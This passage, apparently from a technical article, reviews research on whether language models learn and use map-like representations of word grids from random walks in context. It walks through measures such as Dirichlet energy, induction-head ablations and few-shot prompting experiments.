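fern  coin  wolf  tent
iron  pear  sock  dust
moon  rope  bell  king
```

the prompt might begin "lamp fern coin goat drum wolf". It contains only the walk and never mentions a grid. The model has to predict the next word, and its score is the total probability it gives to the neighbours of the last word. In a later replication, this score reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

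Park and colleagues also averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 words of the walk. They plotted the 16 averages using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. As the walk got longer, the plot came to look like the grid, a change called in-context representation learning. This also happened when the days of the week were arranged in a shuffled circle. However, the usual order of the week still dominated the two main directions, and the new circle appeared only in the next two.

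### Measuring the match

Dirichlet energy measures whether neighbours on the map have similar hidden states. If h with subscript i is the average hidden state for word i, and A with subscript ij is 1 when words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, the energy is

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

A model could bring this to zero by giving every word the same hidden state, so researchers usually divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words. Distance correlation, as used here, is the ordinary correlation between the words' distances in the model and their distances on the map:

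$$D=\operatorname{corr}\left(\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert,\ d_{ij}\right)$$

where d is the number of steps between two places. A good match means low energy and high correlation.

Suppose the map is a line of three words, lamp, goat and drum, and each hidden state is a single number. On the map, lamp and drum are each at distance 1 from goat and at distance 2 from each other.

| | Hidden states | Distances in the model | Normalised energy | Distance correlation |
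|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the walk | 0, 4, 1 | 4, 3, 1 | (16 + 9) / (16 + 9 + 1) = 0.96 | −0.94 |
| After the walk | 0, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 4 | (4 + 4) / (4 + 4 + 16) = 0.33 | 1 |

On the 4-by-4 grid, 24 of the 120 pairs of words are neighbours. Unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so their normalised energy is about 24/120, or 0.20. Hidden states that reproduced the grid exactly would have an energy of 0.04.

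Park and colleagues found that the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. They concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

### Continuing the walk

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use the map for anything else. They studied three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the open model OLMo 2 13B, on 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids and on lines of 16 and 25 words. For the lines, the prompt contained random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. All the models' hidden states came to reflect the maps, though the match later got worse in some cases.

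Their first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, with an instruction to give the next word. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first condition but did poorly in the second, although only an instruction and a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer.

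The hidden states matched the map about equally well in both conditions, and if anything slightly better when the walk was in the user's message, so worse representations can't explain the difference. Walks of 1,500 words did not close the gap. The researchers did not check that the models understood the instruction, which they could have done by listing each word's neighbours in the prompt.

### Applying a rule to the map

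The second experiment required the model to use the map in a new way. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as "two steps down". On the grid above, the examples might be lamp → iron and tent → king, and the probe might be wolf, for which the answer is bell. The words are arbitrary, so the examples make sense only in relation to the map.

The best accuracy was about 40%, reached on the 4-by-4 grid for both one step down and two steps down. For the one-step rule, the answer is always a word that appeared next to the probe word in the walk. Guessing one of those neighbours at random would be right 33.3% of the time on the 4-by-4 grid, 31.2% on the 5-by-5 grid and just over half the time on the lines.

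The two-step rule has no such shortcut, but a model can rule out words it has already seen in the examples. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) point this out for their version of the task in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Of the 16 words on the 4-by-4 grid, six examples use 12 and the probe is another, so a guess among the remaining three is right a third of the time. Lepori and colleagues also used six examples in this case, so 40% is only slightly better than guessing by elimination.

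A model could do much better with just a list of each word's neighbours. On the 4-by-4 grid, only two words, bell and fern, lie two steps from wolf in a straight line. Each shares one neighbour with wolf, whereas diagonally adjacent words share two. The model could therefore narrow the answer to bell and fern, then use the examples to choose the direction. The models' scores suggest that they did not do this reliably.

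### What the controls remove

Lepori and colleagues checked three other explanations for the failures:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is too hard to learn from the examples | Give every word's coordinates in the prompt | Accuracy was usually much higher, and above 75% for some models on the 4-by-4 grid |
| The walk is too short | Extend it to 1,500 words | No improvement |
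| The model doesn't notice that the examples refer to the walk | Show three earlier rounds of walk and examples | Accuracy stayed low |

Giving the coordinates is a version of the stated-rule control in which the prompt states the structure but the model must still infer the rule. This rules out the first explanation for the models that did well, because they could learn "two steps down" from examples once the prompt included the map.

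The longer walk was a necessary check because some of the original walks were only 100 words long. Each model's original length was the one at which its hidden states best matched the map, but a 100-word walk can easily miss some of the 40 pairs of neighbours on a 5-by-5 grid. In a 1,500-word walk on a 4-by-4 grid, each pair comes up about 60 times. But for the rule task, the researchers ran this check only on the largest Gemma model.

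The check on relevance is the weakest. Every round had three examples and used the same words in the same places on a 5-by-5 grid. A model might need more rounds, or rounds with different words, to learn that the map is what matters.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the hidden states of the same words in the walk and in the examples. The energy was higher in the examples, so the map was less clearly present where the model had to use it. They interpret this as further evidence that the representations are "inert", meaning they play no causal role in the new task.

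### Reasoning models

In a transformer, the computation for a token at one layer can use only what lower layers have computed for earlier tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the map of the grid is clear at layer 26 of 32, which leaves few layers for working out a rule from it and applying that rule to later tokens. A reasoning model could get around this problem by writing the map down, because the text it writes passes through all the layers again. Lepori and colleagues suggest that training, or an intervention that makes the map available to earlier layers, might have a similar effect.

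Their third experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 on the rule task, with 1,500-word walks. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt stated the map, both Gemini models scored at ceiling, so neither the rule nor the examples caused the difficulty.

To see whether the Gemini models had worked out the map, the researchers asked them to describe the structure behind a walk. A response counted as correct if it mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put the words in the wrong places. Both models did well but not perfectly. Telling models the size of the grid and that the examples linked one position to another improved accuracy on the rule task, but they still made errors. Knowing that there is a 4-by-4 grid is much easier than placing all 16 words on it, but it isn't enough to apply the rule.

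The models don't seem to have failed because they had too little time to reason. The researchers limited the Gemini models to 5,000 tokens of reasoning to avoid timeouts, but early tests suggested that the limit made little difference. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini set the length of their own reasoning. Listing the neighbours of 16 words takes only 48 entries, so 5,000 tokens should be ample for a model that can identify them.

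Reducing the reasoning had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning budget cannot go below 128 tokens, often did worse on both the rule task and continuing the walk. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no reasoning, sometimes did much better, especially at continuing sequences on lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its hidden states instead of a possibly faulty written analysis. Naming a neighbour also requires only recalling a pair from the prompt, so a long analysis is unnecessary and adds chances for error. Because the two models had different minimum budgets, it is unclear whether they use reasoning differently or whether a little reasoning has a different effect from none.

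### Whether a decodable map is a learned map

The phrase "encodes but does not use" assumes that the model has learned the map researchers can recover from its hidden states. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), Arditi argues for a simpler explanation, that Llama solves the original task by copying. When the word "lamp" comes up, the model finds earlier occurrences of "lamp" and predicts the words that followed them, which in a random walk are always its neighbours.

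Two kinds of attention head do this together. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state, and induction heads use that information to find what came next last time. Arditi switched off different heads and measured Llama's accuracy:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid visible in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
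| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | No |

The grid can therefore remain when the model has lost much of its ability to continue the walk. Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of the previous-token heads. The word before "lamp" in a walk is always one of its neighbours, so lamp's average hidden state contains a little of each neighbour. In a toy model, one round of this mixing applied to 16 random vectors was enough to make a grid appear in the plot.

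If each word's vector has the average of its neighbours' vectors added to it, the normalised Dirichlet energy on a 4-by-4 grid falls from 0.20 to about 0.11. This calculation involves no learning, so a fall in energy is poor evidence that a model has a map rather than traces of which words appeared side by side.

This account also fits two of Lepori and colleagues' results. When the walk is in the user's message, the last token before the answer is a formatting marker, so looking up what followed that marker last time doesn't yield a neighbour. In the examples of a rule, the token before a word is a label such as "Input:" rather than a neighbouring word, so the mixing should be weaker and the energy higher. On this view, the model in both cases has only pairs of words and a way of copying them, rather than a map that it doesn't use.

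Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because the model's accuracy did not follow the curve they expected from it. But that curve describes a model that copies perfectly once it has seen a word once or twice, so the mismatch doesn't rule out copying that improves gradually. Their stronger evidence comes from shifting the last word's hidden state along the two main directions of the plot to match the position of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift and 16% with a random one. These directions therefore affect predictions, but the shift may simply make the model treat the last word as the other word and copy what followed that one.

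Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and learning the structure both occur. They interleaved walks over a grid and a ring, and found that when both used the same 16 words, each layout appeared in its own set of directions. Inserting the final hidden state from a grid prompt into a ring prompt also made the model favour grid neighbours, including pairs that had never occurred in the ring prompt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those pairs could have occurred in the grid prompt, and a state taken from a late layer may already contain a copied prediction. Their energy measure, on which lower values mean a better match, also got worse, rising from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with a long one.

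A cleaner test withholds some word pairs from the context. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each place on a hidden 4-by-4 grid had four words, and the walk produced one of them at random each time it visited that place. Some pairs of words from neighbouring places never occurred in the context, yet the model still predicted them. It can't have copied those pairs, so it must have learned something about which words belong to the same place.

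The way researchers average the hidden states adds some uncertainty to all the plots. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replicated the original finding and noted that some words appear more often than others in a window of 50 words. On a 4-by-4 grid, a random walk visits a corner half as often as a central place, so the average for a corner word uses about two occurrences and the average for a central word uses about four.

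Models can thus learn some structure beyond the pairs they have seen, but neither a grid-like plot nor low energy is enough to show that they have done so in a particular case. For the models in Lepori and colleagues' study, "decodable but not used" is a safer description than "learned but not used". The researchers inferred from the models' wrong answers that the map was not used. They did not alter the hidden states to see whether predictions changed.

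### Solved problems make the map more useful

Matsutani and colleagues found that models do better on the two-step task when the prompt first shows solved problems. Each solved problem has its own walk, its own examples of the rule and a final answer, with the words placed differently on the map. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families as the number of solved problems increased, up to 32. It also rose when the solved problems used maps of a different shape from the one in the test.

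This raises the question of relevance again. Lepori and colleagues had found no benefit from three earlier rounds, but the new prompts contained more rounds and changed the words each time. Accuracy was well below that of the full prompt when the solved problems left out the walks, left out the examples of the rule or gave random answers. The prompt seems to have needed to show how the examples relate to a walk.

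Adding solved problems did not make the map clearer in the walk. In the three Qwen3 models that Matsutani and colleagues studied most closely, a simple classifier could identify neighbouring words from the hidden states of the walk about as well with no solved problems as with 32, and the energy in the walk hardly changed. But the energy of the words in the examples fell, so the map became clearer there, where Lepori and colleagues had found that it faded.

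To test whether the models were using the map, the researchers removed the directions that encoded it and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. The extra damage was greater with 16 solved problems than with none in all 15 combinations of model and map, and significantly so in 12. They conclude that solved problems increase the use of the map. The separate figures make the result less clear. For Qwen3-4B on the 4-by-4 grid, the average drop in the log probability of the right answer was:

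| Directions removed | No solved problems | 16 solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Those that encode the map | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Random directions | 0.221 | 0.052 |

Removing the map did about the same damage in both conditions. The difference grew because the model became less sensitive to the random removal. The model may still have relied relatively more on the map, but this isn't a direct increase in the map's effect.

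Much of the improvement in accuracy also came from ruling out words. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well when the researchers shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroys the information about neighbours. The models had apparently learned from the solved problems that the answer is a word the examples have not used. Matsutani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a model was right when it chose one of the three remaining words. Llama-3.2-3B did modestly better than the one third expected from guessing, and larger models did much better.

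The best evidence that models can use the map comes from newer closed models. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 solved problems. Shuffling the walk clearly lowered its score and those of the other two closed models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. The researchers told all three models to answer without explanation and set their reasoning to low or none, so the models were not relying on a long written analysis.

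Given these results, the 2025 collapse on grids is a poor guide to what current models can do with suitable prompts. The results don't show how well current models would do if they could reason at length but had only a walk and a few examples. Nobody appears to have published that test. It should include both the stated map and the shuffled walk, so that a model can't score highly by elimination alone.
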